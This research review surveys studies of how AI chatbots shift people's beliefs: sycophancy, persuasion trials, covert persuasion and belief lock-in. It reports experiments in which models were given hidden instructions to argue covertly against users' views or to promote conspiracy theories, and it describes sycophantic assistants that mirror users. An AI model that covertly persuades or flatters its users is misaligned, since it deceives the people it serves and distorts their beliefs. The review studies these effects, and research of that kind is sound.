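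A smaller study found less effect on opinions. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss three policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that ranged from objective to strongly sycophantic. People changed their opinion rating in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between versions. Opinions moved further from neutral in 19% of discussions with the objective version and in 26–28% with the others, which fits the results on extremity. The objective version lowered people's confidence in 14% of discussions, compared with 4% for the ordinary model, but this difference was no longer clear after correcting for the number of tests. With about 50 people per version and three or four exchanges per discussion, the study could easily have missed modest effects.

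Sycophancy widens the range of answers in one respect. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking a chatbot whether films are getting longer, or whether they are getting shorter. The chatbot is likely to say yes to either question. If an assistant supports whatever its user claims to think, the user can get it to take almost any position. Ben could get a warm defence of the tram by pretending to favour it. But if he is honest about his views, he will mostly hear support for them.

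He could also ask for the case against his view, or tell the assistant to judge his claims on their merits. The results for GPT-5.4-mini suggest that such an instruction works, but people may like the answers less. Participants in Naveed and Fain's study rated their satisfaction with the objective version at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4 for the ordinary model, and found it less respectful and less trustworthy. The instruction may have changed the assistant's tone as well as how often it agreed, so a friendlier way of disagreeing might reduce the drop in ratings.

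## How far one conversation moves a belief

The range of beliefs a user can reach depends partly on how the user responds to what the assistant writes. Randomised trials of single conversations measure this response. The average shift estimates how far one conversation moves a belief, and its direction shows whether people move away from arguments they oppose, as biased assimilation predicts.

### Nine minutes of political argument

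*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, covering 707 political issues and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100. Some then talked with a model instructed to persuade them of a set position, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average and shifted agreement by 9.4 points.

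A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 41% further than a 200-word persuasive message written by GPT-4o. Models instructed to concentrate on facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models instructed only to be as persuasive as possible. Across the eight sets of instructions that Hackenburg and colleagues compared, each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of 0.3 points. An assistant with only three arguments for the tram will therefore probably move Ben less than one with twenty.

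More claims also tended to mean more false ones. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. But the false claims don't seem to be why people were persuaded, because telling another model to make up information did not significantly increase its persuasive effect.

Personalisation added less than half a point on average, even when the model knew the person's starting opinion and their reasons for it. An assistant's memory may therefore affect which answers a user sees more than how persuasive those answers are.

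### Do people recoil from the other side?

Hackenburg and colleagues found that people who initially disagreed with the model's position moved 15.2 points towards it, well above the average for all participants. This is the reverse of what biased assimilation predicts.

Conversations with AI also shifted support for candidates for office, where loyalties are usually stronger. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in a national election. The conversations had larger effects than those usually seen with video advertisements. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that models arguing for Donald Trump moved Kamala Harris's voters towards him, and models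 arguing for Harris moved Trump's voters towards her. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the shift did not depend on hiding that aim.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked people who believed a conspiracy theory to discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which replied with evidence against it. Belief in the theory fell by about 20%, even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs.

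*Science* later published an expression of concern about this paper. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data on 2,044 believers, and the reduction was still about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

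Other trials have found similar results. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites the AI Trials Observatory, a running review by Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg, in which conspiracy belief fell by an average of 0.45 SD across nine trials. In the paper's own experiment, one openly persuasive conversation about a universal basic income moved people 0.36 SD against their starting view.

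An average can hide a minority whose beliefs moved away from the position being argued. To count them, researchers would need to compare the share of people who moved away with the same share in a control group, since some people give a different rating the second time for no particular reason. People who hate being contradicted might also leave such a conversation in everyday life. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study could stop after two turns and still be paid, but conversations averaged seven turns.

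### The same person, argued both ways

Biased assimilation also implies that a message and its opposite have the same effect. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Across their experiments, they randomly assigned 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory to a model that argued for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, average belief started at 55 out of 100. It rose 13.6 points among people who heard the case for the theory and fell 12.1 points among those who heard the case against it.

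If a belief of 55 corresponds to an affinity of 0.1, a step size of 0.1 would move the belief to about 55.5, whichever side the model argued. A larger step size would move it further, but still in the same direction for both sides. Dean and Morgenstern's rule does not describe how the average person responds to an assistant's arguments, though it may describe tastes for films or music.

A simpler rule fits better:

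new belief = old belief + share × (argued position − old belief),

where the argued position is 100 for a model that supports the claim and 0 for one that opposes it. The share takes the place of the step size. It is the fraction of the gap that one conversation closes.

| Participants | What the model argued | Average shift | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy believers (2024) | Against | About a fifth of starting belief | 20% |
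| Unsure, GPT-4o without safeguards (2026) | For | +13.6 | 30% |
| Unsure, GPT-4o without safeguards (2026) | Against | −12.1 | 22% |
| Unsure, GPT-4o told to be accurate (2026) | For | +4.6 | About 10% |
| Unsure, GPT-4o told to be accurate (2026) | Against | −11.0 | 21% |

Hackenburg and colleagues' result for opponents is similar. If opponents started at an average between 20 and 40, a shift of 15.2 points closed 19–25% of the gap. The rule also explains why opponents, who had further to go, moved more than others. It may not hold for people with strong views, because the shift in Velez and colleagues' trial was, if anything, smaller among those who started further from neutral.

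Reporting effects in standard deviations (SD) can obscure this agreement. The 12.1-point fall among unsure participants was 1.06 SD, more than twice the Observatory's average. This is mainly because people selected for being unsure give similar ratings, and the SD of theirs was only about 11 points. If it had been 25 points, the same fall would have been 0.48 SD.

### What changes the size of the shift

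How far a conversation moves a belief varies between assistants and between versions of the same assistant. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved participants by 8.6 points and the March 2025 version moved them by 11.8. When a company updates its assistant, it can change how far users' beliefs move without changing which positions the assistant will argue.

Some people are easier to move than others. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues used a machine-learning method to estimate, from personal characteristics, how far apart the two opposite conversations would leave a person. The gap was 17.5 points for the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 for the most movable. Political identity and age made no reliable difference. People who trusted AI more were easier to move in either direction, but frequent users were harder to move. This is some reason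 to doubt that heavy users are the most exposed, although they may differ from other people in many ways besides their experience with AI.

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), Orchinik and Rand gave some participants a short warning before they talked with a model instructed to change their attitude or belief. Across two studies with 3,208 people, warnings reduced the persuasive effect by about 46%. How wary Ben is therefore matters about as much as anything the assistant does, and his wariness would affect how he responds to good arguments as well as bad ones.

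### Influence without an argument

In an experiment published in *PNAS Nexus* in March 2026, Matthew Shu, Daniel Karell and colleagues at Yale compared GPT-4o's default summaries of two events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and a series of student protests, with Wikipedia's summaries. AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* reports that the AI summaries influenced readers' opinions even though the facts were accurate and nobody had asked the model to persuade. Karell called the effects modest and suggested that they could compound with frequent use, but a study of single summaries can't establish that they do.

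The comparison shows that two accounts of the same event can leave people with different opinions even when every sentence in both is accurate. It doesn't show that one source is neutral and the other biased, because Wikipedia's editors also choose what to include.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues saw a stronger version of this when they told GPT-4o to argue for conspiracy theories using only accurate claims. In about 15% of the conversations, the model did not argue for the theory and often argued against it. Belief still rose by 4.6 points on average across all the conversations, including these. When the model did argue for the theory, it seems to have selected true but suggestive facts and left out the context.

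AI writing tools can change users' opinions as they write. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues at Cornell had 2,582 people write about contested issues, some with an autocomplete tool that suggested text favouring one side. In a later survey, the opinions of those who had used the tool had moved towards that side. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that the shift was roughly half a point on a five-point scale and occurred even among people who did not accept the suggestions. Most participants noticed neither the bias nor the change in their views.

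The researchers deliberately slanted the suggestions, so the result is weak evidence of how biased ordinary writing tools are. It differs from the persuasion trials in that warning people about the bias, before or after the task, had no meaningful effect. People who have been told to expect an argument can look for its weak points, but they may not recognize a suggested half-sentence as an argument.

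### How much of the shift lasts

Several teams contacted their participants again later.

| Trial | Time since the conversation | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o on UK politics | One month | 36–42% of the shift |
| Lin and colleagues, US voters | Some weeks | About a third |
| Velez and colleagues, views on social media | Three weeks | 60% |
| Costello, Pennycook and Rand, conspiracy beliefs | Two months | Effect still present |

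The figure for US voters comes from PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. The third row is from a separate test in which Velez and colleagues paid 2,922 people to discuss social media with a chatbot that was either positive about it or balanced. The two groups differed by 0.17 SD at first and 0.10 SD three weeks later.

At the rates Hackenburg and colleagues measured, a political shift of 9.4 points would shrink to between 3.4 and 3.9 points after a month. So the range of beliefs a user can reach is much wider right after a conversation than a few weeks later, unless the user returns to the subject. Changes in conspiracy beliefs may last longer because a specific piece of evidence stays persuasive once learned, whereas people keep hearing other messages about policies and candidates. This is only a guess, since no trial has compared the two kinds of belief with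 the same participants and the same follow-up.

A second conversation can also undo the first. Immediately after the experiments that promoted conspiracy theories, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told participants that the model had misled them and had another copy of it rebut the false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. Outside an experiment, a user who picks up a false belief from an assistant will seldom be corrected so quickly or told that the assistant misled them.

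### Beliefs that come within reach

These trials can be read as evidence that assistants could lead people wherever a company wants, but they also imply that a user can get a case against their own view that is good enough to move them. Ben's belief starts at 40. With a share of 20%, a good case for the tram moves it to 52 and a good case against it moves it to 32, so a single conversation gives him a range of 20 points.

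The conspiracy believers are the clearest example. Many had presumably met people who thought they were wrong, but still believed. Few friends or relatives could answer a particular person's reasons with detailed evidence on the spot, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI is more persuasive than even expert persuaders. For someone whose whole circle shares one opinion, an assistant that can argue any side well may let them reach beliefs they otherwise never would.

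Some of this extra range is worth little. In Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' second experiment, conversations with standard GPT-4o arguing for and against a conspiracy theory left people about 25 points apart. When the researchers told the model to be accurate, the gap fell to about 16 points, almost entirely because the case for the conspiracy theory became weaker. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories even when told to promote them, so belief fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, given the same instructions, raised belief by 23 points. GPT-5.2 leaves its users with a narrower range, but mostly by not moving them towards false beliefs, since a fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

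On questions without a settled answer, where a wide range of beliefs is more clearly valuable, the benefit of a persuasive AI depends on whether users hear the opposing side. In all the persuasion trials, the researchers told the model which side to argue, and in those on policies and candidates they also chose the topic. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would keep up long, demanding political discussions with an AI outside a survey. Sharma, Liao and Xiao found that people who choose their own questions seldom ask for the side they oppose.

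An assistant could present the other side without waiting for the user to ask, as ChatGPT did when Leung and Urminsky told it to cover several perspectives. The conspiracy believers might not have asked for the evidence against their theories, and they heard it only because the researchers had instructed GPT-4 Turbo to supply it.

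## What studies that follow users for days or months have found

In the persuasion trials, people talked once with a model that argued for a position. In everyday use, people return to an assistant for weeks, which gives small effects time to add up. But they ask mostly about things other than politics, so the assistant has few chances to argue for a position. Velez and colleagues tested persuasion under these conditions in the summer of 2026.

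### Eight weeks of covert argument

The researchers invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use a website that worked much like ChatGPT, with web search, voice and a choice of two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. People who already used another assistant could bring a file of their preferences. For four weeks, participants got used to the site through small paid tasks, such as planning a trip. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for eight weeks, and paid them for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

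- In the covert group (1,422 people), a hidden instruction told the assistant to argue against the user's view on a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions attached.
- In the control group (1,106 people), the assistant had no such instruction.
- The open-conversation group (632 people) used the same assistant as the control group, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

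The hidden instruction allowed the assistant to bring up basic income at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted, such as when the user was already discussing jobs or taxes. Velez and colleagues chose this topic because few Americans have firm views on it and everyday questions about money and work give the assistant many chances to mention it.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
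|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the side argued | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 SD | 0.31 to 0.41 SD |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift in a hypothetical vote on $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The one-point shift in the vote could easily be chance, since its confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points.

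The covert assistant often failed to deliver its message. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen it mention basic income. The researchers then added an economics news story and a list of suggested topics to everyone's home page, and the share rose to 60% by the end of the study. Only 44% of the group had a conversation in which the assistant clearly argued its assigned side.

The instructions for and against basic income differed only in the side they named, but the assistant did not follow them equally. People it was meant to persuade to support basic income had an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned the policy, compared with 1.8 for people it was meant to persuade to oppose it. The assistant also tended to acknowledge the policy's benefits before arguing against it.

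The rarity of arguments in the covert conversations explains only part of the gap between the two results. When Velez and colleagues adjusted for people who never received an argument, the covert effect doubled to 0.068 SD, still about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert arguments were also much shorter. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences about basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one.

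### No sign of a build-up

If small effects add up, people who hear more arguments should change their views more. The researchers used conversations from the first four weeks to predict who would give the assistant the most openings to persuade them. The third of participants with the most predicted openings later averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but the effect was no larger in the group with more. This is weak evidence about heavy exposure, because the groups differed by only about one short remark per person.

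Seven weekly surveys also showed no growth. The estimates ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD, and none differed clearly from zero. But each estimate had a margin of error of almost 0.04 SD, so the surveys could have missed a slow rise to the 0.034 SD found at the end.

The effect may have faded between remarks. It was 0.099 SD among people who had given the assistant an opportunity to make one in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 SD among those who had done so in the previous week. Fading would explain why the effect did not accumulate, but the researchers had not planned this analysis, and people who talk about money the day before a survey may differ from those who don't.

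The covert group also rated the assistant 0.13 SD higher than the control group did on trying to persuade them, and 0.12 SD higher on bias. They were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they sent about as many messages and trusted it about as much. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would struggle to persuade users both effectively and secretly. Their results support this for a hidden instruction on a single topic. The trial did not test whether a company could succeed by training a model to be more persuasive or by feeding it slanted sources.

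In the site's records, abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations, immigration in 0.3% and the 2026 midterm elections in about 0.7%. Velez and colleagues also cite an analysis by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, of 250,000 US conversations from the last week of September 2026. Of these, 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and about one in 10,000 asked for advice on how to vote. These shares are small, but at the 5.75% rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would have about 30 a year on such issues.

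### Gaps in the eight-week trial

The trial measured current belief, specifically support for a policy. It can't show how ordinary use of an assistant affects people's opinions, because all three groups used one for the whole twelve weeks. If ordinary answers had made everyone more moderate or more certain, the groups would have changed together, and comparing them would not have revealed the effect.

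*Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* proposes a six-month field experiment on this question and sets out two opposing predictions. One is that deliberating with an assistant moderates people's views, and the other is that a sycophantic assistant mirrors those views back to them. The experiment has no results yet, and according to the paper, nobody has adequately tested either prediction in everyday use over a politically meaningful period.

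*Divergent Paths to Depolarization (2026)* included people who worked without AI. In two sessions, 469 Americans argued for or against their own political view, either with GPT-5.1 or in a writing exercise. Whether the chatbot was designed to win the argument or to look for common ground shaped how the task affected feelings between political groups. Because all participants did an assigned task, the experiment doesn't measure how life with an assistant differs from life without one.

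The eight-week trial also could not have detected a change in how open people are to argument. Suppose that eight weeks of gentle objections didn't change people's support for basic income but made them readier to take the other side seriously. Their survey answers would stay the same, but a later conversation could move them further than before. Or the objections might have made them wary, so that a later conversation would move them less. In both cases their reachable belief range would have changed even though their current belief had not. To detect this, the researchers would have had to give the covert group the open conversation as well, but that group chatted with an assistant about autumn at the end of the trial instead.

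The open-conversation group does provide some evidence about range. After people had used an ordinary assistant for twelve weeks, a single conversation still moved them 0.36 SD against their earlier view, so regular use had not stopped them from changing their minds on this issue. Nobody knows whether the same people would have moved more at the start. In a test before the launch, the two models shifted other participants by 0.56 and 0.82 SD, but those participants came from an online survey panel rather than the electoral roll, so the difference is not evidence that use makes people harder to persuade.

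*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports a two-wave trial with 1,968 people that directly measured how firmly they held their attitudes. The main result was that GPT-4 made people hold their attitudes less firmly, but not more firmly. People who hold an opinion less firmly are presumably easier to move, so firmness is closer than agreement ratings to measuring the range of beliefs they can reach. However, Rathje and colleagues found that sycophantic chatbots made people more certain, so the direction of the effect probably depends on how the assistant behaves.

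Velez and colleagues had also planned to repeat the final survey four weeks later. They cancelled the repeat because the covert effect was so small, which means they can't say how long the much larger effect of the open conversation lasted.

### Shifts that fade and opinions that stay put

The same researchers did follow participants in their earlier social media test for more than three weeks. The favourable chatbot's effect had shrunk to 0.10 SD after three weeks, was between 0.06 and 0.08 SD in later surveys up to eight weeks, and was 0.03 SD by nine weeks, too small to distinguish from zero.

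The effect on one item seemed to last better than the others. After eight weeks, people who had heard the favourable case still agreed less, by about 0.1 SD, that scientists consider social media harmful. This is a factual belief, so the result fits the idea that factual claims outlast changes in attitude, but the differences between items are small enough to be due to chance.

*Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, followed people for 18 weeks after they talked with a GPT-3.5 chatbot about free trade or a legal market in kidneys. The chatbot used one of four kinds of argument. All four changed attitudes at first, and most of the changes remained a week later. After seven weeks, only arguments told as stories still had a detectable effect on their own, but the four kinds combined still had one after 18 weeks. Dividing people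 into four groups makes each result noisier, so the apparent advantage of stories may not be real. People who remembered the conversation vividly had changed more, but remembering the argument accurately made no difference.

A single conversation can therefore have an effect that lasts for months, at least on topics people seldom think about. Repeated conversations on the same topic might have a larger effect. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from an Italian project in which 770 adults each had four weekly conversations in the spring of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 or Mistral Large, and each person kept the same model and topic throughout. The topics were climate change, health misinformation and math anxiety.

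These were structured debates of ten exchanges each. Participants had to open with at least 50 words, and on-screen cards encouraged them to challenge the model. Hidden instructions told the model to point out fallacies in the participant's arguments and not to let the participant change the subject. Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 100 how convinced they still were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion.

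The same team, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, reports the results in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*. People's conviction showed "longitudinal inertia", meaning it tended to stay the same from week to week, and the team suggests that people were partly anchored to their initial views. They conclude that only some people were open to persuasion.

This measures current belief only indirectly, because participants judged for themselves how much they had changed, and people can be poor judges of that. Someone who has just defended a position in ten messages may also want to look consistent. The study had no comparison group that skipped the conversations, and fewer than a third of the 2,644 people who registered completed all four sessions with usable data. Those who stayed may have been unusually patient or interested. The results give little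 support to the idea that weekly debates with a model steadily weaken people's convictions. They are less informative about the range of beliefs people could reach, because the researchers didn't test where a person would have ended up after asking the model for the opposite case.

### Better answers without better judgement

An assistant can also change how well people judge new claims by themselves, which affects the beliefs they can reach without it. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people in the United States and Britain for a month. In sessions at the start, after two weeks and after four, each person judged whether headlines paired with images were real news or fakes made with AI. They then discussed the same items with GPT-4o, which tried to persuade them of the correct answer, and finally judged new items without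 help.

In the conversations, people who started out wrong changed their answer 81% of the time, and accuracy on the items discussed rose by about 21 percentage points on average. The gain was 22 points in the first session, 15 in the second and 26 in the last.

Participants' unaided judgement did not improve. Their accuracy before talking to the AI in the last session was 6.8 points lower than a month earlier, a difference that could be due to chance. Accuracy on the new items at the end of each session fell by 15.3 points over the month, and almost all of that drop came from participants mistaking fake items for real ones.

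Rani and colleagues warn that AI help may degrade people's ability to detect misinformation in the long run. The larger fall is weak evidence for this, because people judged those items straight after a long session, when they may have been tired or used to relying on the AI. The study also had no group that practised without an assistant, which might also have declined as the novelty wore off. The study better supports the conclusion that a month of being corrected taught people little about spotting fakes.

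Conversation style may have made a difference. People whose AI asked guiding questions tended to be better at spotting fakes before they had any help, while those whose AI gave the answer away at the start tended to be worse. These are correlations from a small exploratory analysis, so they can't show that questions teach people more than answers do.

In this study, people's judgments of particular headlines showed their current beliefs. Their accuracy without an assistant is a separate measure, but it could affect both their current beliefs and the range of beliefs they can reach. If someone can correct a false belief only with an assistant's help, the beliefs they can reach depend more on what that assistant tells them.

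### Who people turn to

People can also hear a different view by asking someone else. If regular use of an assistant makes them less inclined to ask other people, they could lose a source of disagreement even if the assistant's answers vary.

In a 28-day trial with OpenAI, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*) asked 981 people to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose AI, a human or both to discuss a personal issue.

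| Assigned topics | Would choose AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Own choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

Shi and colleagues found that daily use of ChatGPT increased people's preference for confiding in AI only when they could talk about personal matters, including when they chose the topics themselves, which is closest to normal use. The group assigned to personal topics started out leaning 11 points further towards AI, a wide gap for randomly formed groups. The analysis included only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, so uneven losses across groups may partly explain this gap. The researchers still found a clear difference after adjusting for starting preferences.

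Their shorter experiments suggest that even one conversation can have this effect. After a five-minute exchange about an emotional experience, 70.1% of people who had talked with an AI said they would choose AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked with a stranger. The conversation influenced this choice regardless of which partner people had originally wanted.

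Preferences about whom to confide in are closer to the preferences studied in recommender research, where exposure changes what a person wants next, than to political beliefs or a range of them. The participants reported what they would choose, and Shi and colleagues did not check whether they actually confided less in friends or family.

Sycophancy may draw people more strongly to AI assistants. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying (2026)* covers five studies with 3,075 people, including one in which a representative US sample discussed personal dilemmas with AI over three weeks. When people could choose, most preferred the sycophantic version to more balanced ones because the conversation was easy and they felt understood, not for better advice. The studies looked at satisfaction with human contact, so they don't show whether people's opinions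 also narrowed.

### Familiarity and memory

An assistant with memory could plausibly gain influence as it learns more about the user. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, tested this at Google DeepMind with 992 people who discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One version remembered earlier sessions, another had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a control version knew nothing about the user.

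Each day, participants felt closer to the chatbot and rated it as more competent and more useful. These ratings rose at about the same rate for all three versions, although people clearly noticed when the chatbot had information about them. Participants also became more willing to take its advice, though those who used a personalised version were at first less willing than the control group. The chatbot's memory can't have caused this initial difference, because on the first day it had nothing to remember. The instructions to personalise answers may have changed the chatbot's manner.

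Akbulut and colleagues attribute the growing closeness to repeated exposure. But all the participants talked with a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether the closeness grew because of the conversations or because participants answered the same questions five days in a row. The evidence that personalisation added little is stronger, because it comes from comparing randomly assigned groups. It is also consistent with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that personalisation made political arguments only slightly more persuasive. But five days is a short time for a memory feature to matter, and many people have used the same assistant for years.

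Memory made some difference. People revealed more about themselves to the version with a memory as the week went on, and in a task on the last day they accepted more of its plausible suggestions, but no more of its impossible ones. These results are tentative because the team did not correct them for the number of tests it ran. The trial measured neither people's opinions on public questions nor the range of opinions they could reach. It did find changes in trust and in willingness to take advice, which could affect how much a later answer changes someone's beliefs.

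### Three years of conversation histories

Usage logs cover much longer periods than any of these trials. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 300 people in the United States and four European countries, who requested their data from OpenAI and donated it. Their dataset, InVivoGPT, contains about 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026. Participants all had at least 100 conversations and had used ChatGPT for at least 90 days, so the sample consists of committed users.

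Their topics became more varied. Karnam and colleagues measured the variety of each person's topics with the logarithmic formula that Wright and colleagues used for claims, but without the final exponential. The average rose from about 1.0 in May 2024 to 1.7 by mid-2025. If they used natural logarithms, that is like going from 2.7 equally common topics to 5.5. Health and finance were the most common topics overall.

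Part of the increase could come from heavier use, since a person who has 40 conversations in a month will usually touch on more topics than one who has five. Asking about more topics also doesn't necessarily widen the range of beliefs a person can reach. Ben could go from asking only about trams to asking about trams, diets and pensions, and hear one side of the argument on each. The logs contain no surveys of people's beliefs, so they don't measure what people currently believe or the range of beliefs they could reach.

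Karnam and colleagues measured how often the assistant influences what people ask. They looked for replies that ended with a follow-up question or a suggestion, and checked whether the user took it up. ChatGPT ended its reply this way in about 43% of exchanges, and users went along with it in a little under half of those. The share of conversations in which the user followed at least one suggestion rose from about 11% to almost 50% over the period.

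Longer conversations contain more suggestions, so they would raise that share even if users were no more compliant. The language model that labelled the exchanges also agreed with human judges only 75% of the time, and many of the suggestions were probably trivial, such as an offer to shorten an email. Even so, the messages a user would plausibly send can depend on what the assistant suggests. If the assistant ends its answer about trams by offering to explain the case for them, Ben may say yes, even though he would never have asked for that argument.

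## Whether whole populations are converging

Very large numbers of people talk to the same few assistants, and companies can train new versions on what those people write. An assistant could therefore repeat a common view back to users, who could mistake this for independent support, making the view more common still. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this loop can end in lock-in, where a set of beliefs is dominant and persists because feedback has crowded out the alternatives. The paper presents a mathematical model, a simulation and an analysis of real conversations.

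### Counting the same evidence twice

In the model, many people and one AI try to estimate the same unknown number, such as how many minutes a tram would save the average commuter. At each step, everyone takes a new reading, which is right on average but contains a random error. The AI combines everybody's beliefs into one estimate, and each person then combines that estimate with their own readings.

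Two trust weights control the mixing. One sets how much the AI counts each person's belief, and the other sets how much each person counts the AI's. The listener accepts the speaker's stated certainty in full at a weight of 1 and divides it by ten at a weight of 0.1.

Ben treats the AI's estimate as new evidence, although it already includes his own readings. The AI then learns from Ben's updated belief as if he had formed it alone, so both of them count the same evidence twice. Suppose there are 100 users, both weights are 0.2, and one of Ben's readings starts with a weight of 1. The AI gives that reading a weight of 0.2. Each user who hears the AI's estimate then gives the reading a weight of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which adds up to 4 across all 100 users. The table tracks this repeated counting.

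| Both trust weights | After one trip through the AI | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 16 | 64 |

If N is the number of users plus the AI, each trip multiplies the total by

(N − 1) × the AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI.

Qiu and colleagues proved that everyone's belief approaches the truth if this product is 1 or less. If it is greater than 1, the earliest readings outweigh the later ones because they have gone round the loop most often, and the group becomes ever more certain of a value that is almost surely wrong. With 100 users and one AI, trust weights just above 0.1 are enough to push the product above 1.

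The error can be small. Independent errors mostly cancel, so the average of 100 people's first readings typically misses the truth by a tenth of one person's usual error. The more serious problem is that later evidence can't correct the mistake. Beliefs also converge when the product is below 1, because everyone approaches the same true value, so researchers can't tell lock-in from learning by a shrinking spread alone.

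Qiu and colleagues point out that trust tends to shrink as groups grow, so even a billion users may not be enough to pass the threshold. They suggest that a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a private talk with five friends. If the AI gave each of 100 users a weight of 1/100, the product would equal the users' trust in the AI, and lock-in would occur only if people trusted the AI more than they trusted themselves. The same would hold for a billion users with a weight of one billionth each.

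The users in this version of the model also never talk to one another. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) simulated groups whose members talk to each other, and found that an AI changed collective opinion more when the members were alike. A neutral AI had less influence in a varied group. People who hear a range of views elsewhere may therefore be less exposed to the loop than the threshold implies.

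### A hundred simulated people

For the simulation, Qiu and colleagues replaced the numbers with written opinions. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small language model, played 100 people and an expert they consulted. The four topics came from Reddit's Change My View forum and included whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the expert read everyone's opinion and issued a combined statement, and the simulated people revised their opinions according to an assigned level of trust. Another model scored each opinion from 0 to 1, with 0 and 1 as opposite extremes.

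On all four topics, the agents converged near 0.1 or 0.9. On the legacy of the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, they started in two camps with an overall average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds almost all were around 0.9.

Some of this convergence follows from the set-up, because the agents had instructions to trust the expert, received no new evidence and consulted nobody else. The mathematical model doesn't explain why the agents went to an extreme. If people start with an average of 0.5 and keep recounting their early views, they should settle near 0.5. The drift to 0.9 probably comes from how GPT-4.1 Nano merges and rewrites opinions.

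Groups of language models can also agree far more readily than people. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, replayed 100 human discussions of a logic puzzle, giving each agent a real participant's initial answer. In the 45 groups where every person spoke, 51% of the human groups reached full agreement, compared with 85% of the agent groups in chat mode and 96% in reasoning mode. When Shao relabelled the puzzle's cards so that the model could not rely on the well-known answer, 99% of the reasoning-mode groups still agreed, mostly on a wrong answer. But Shao also reports that agents converged too little on a subjective task, so the bias may not carry over to political opinions.

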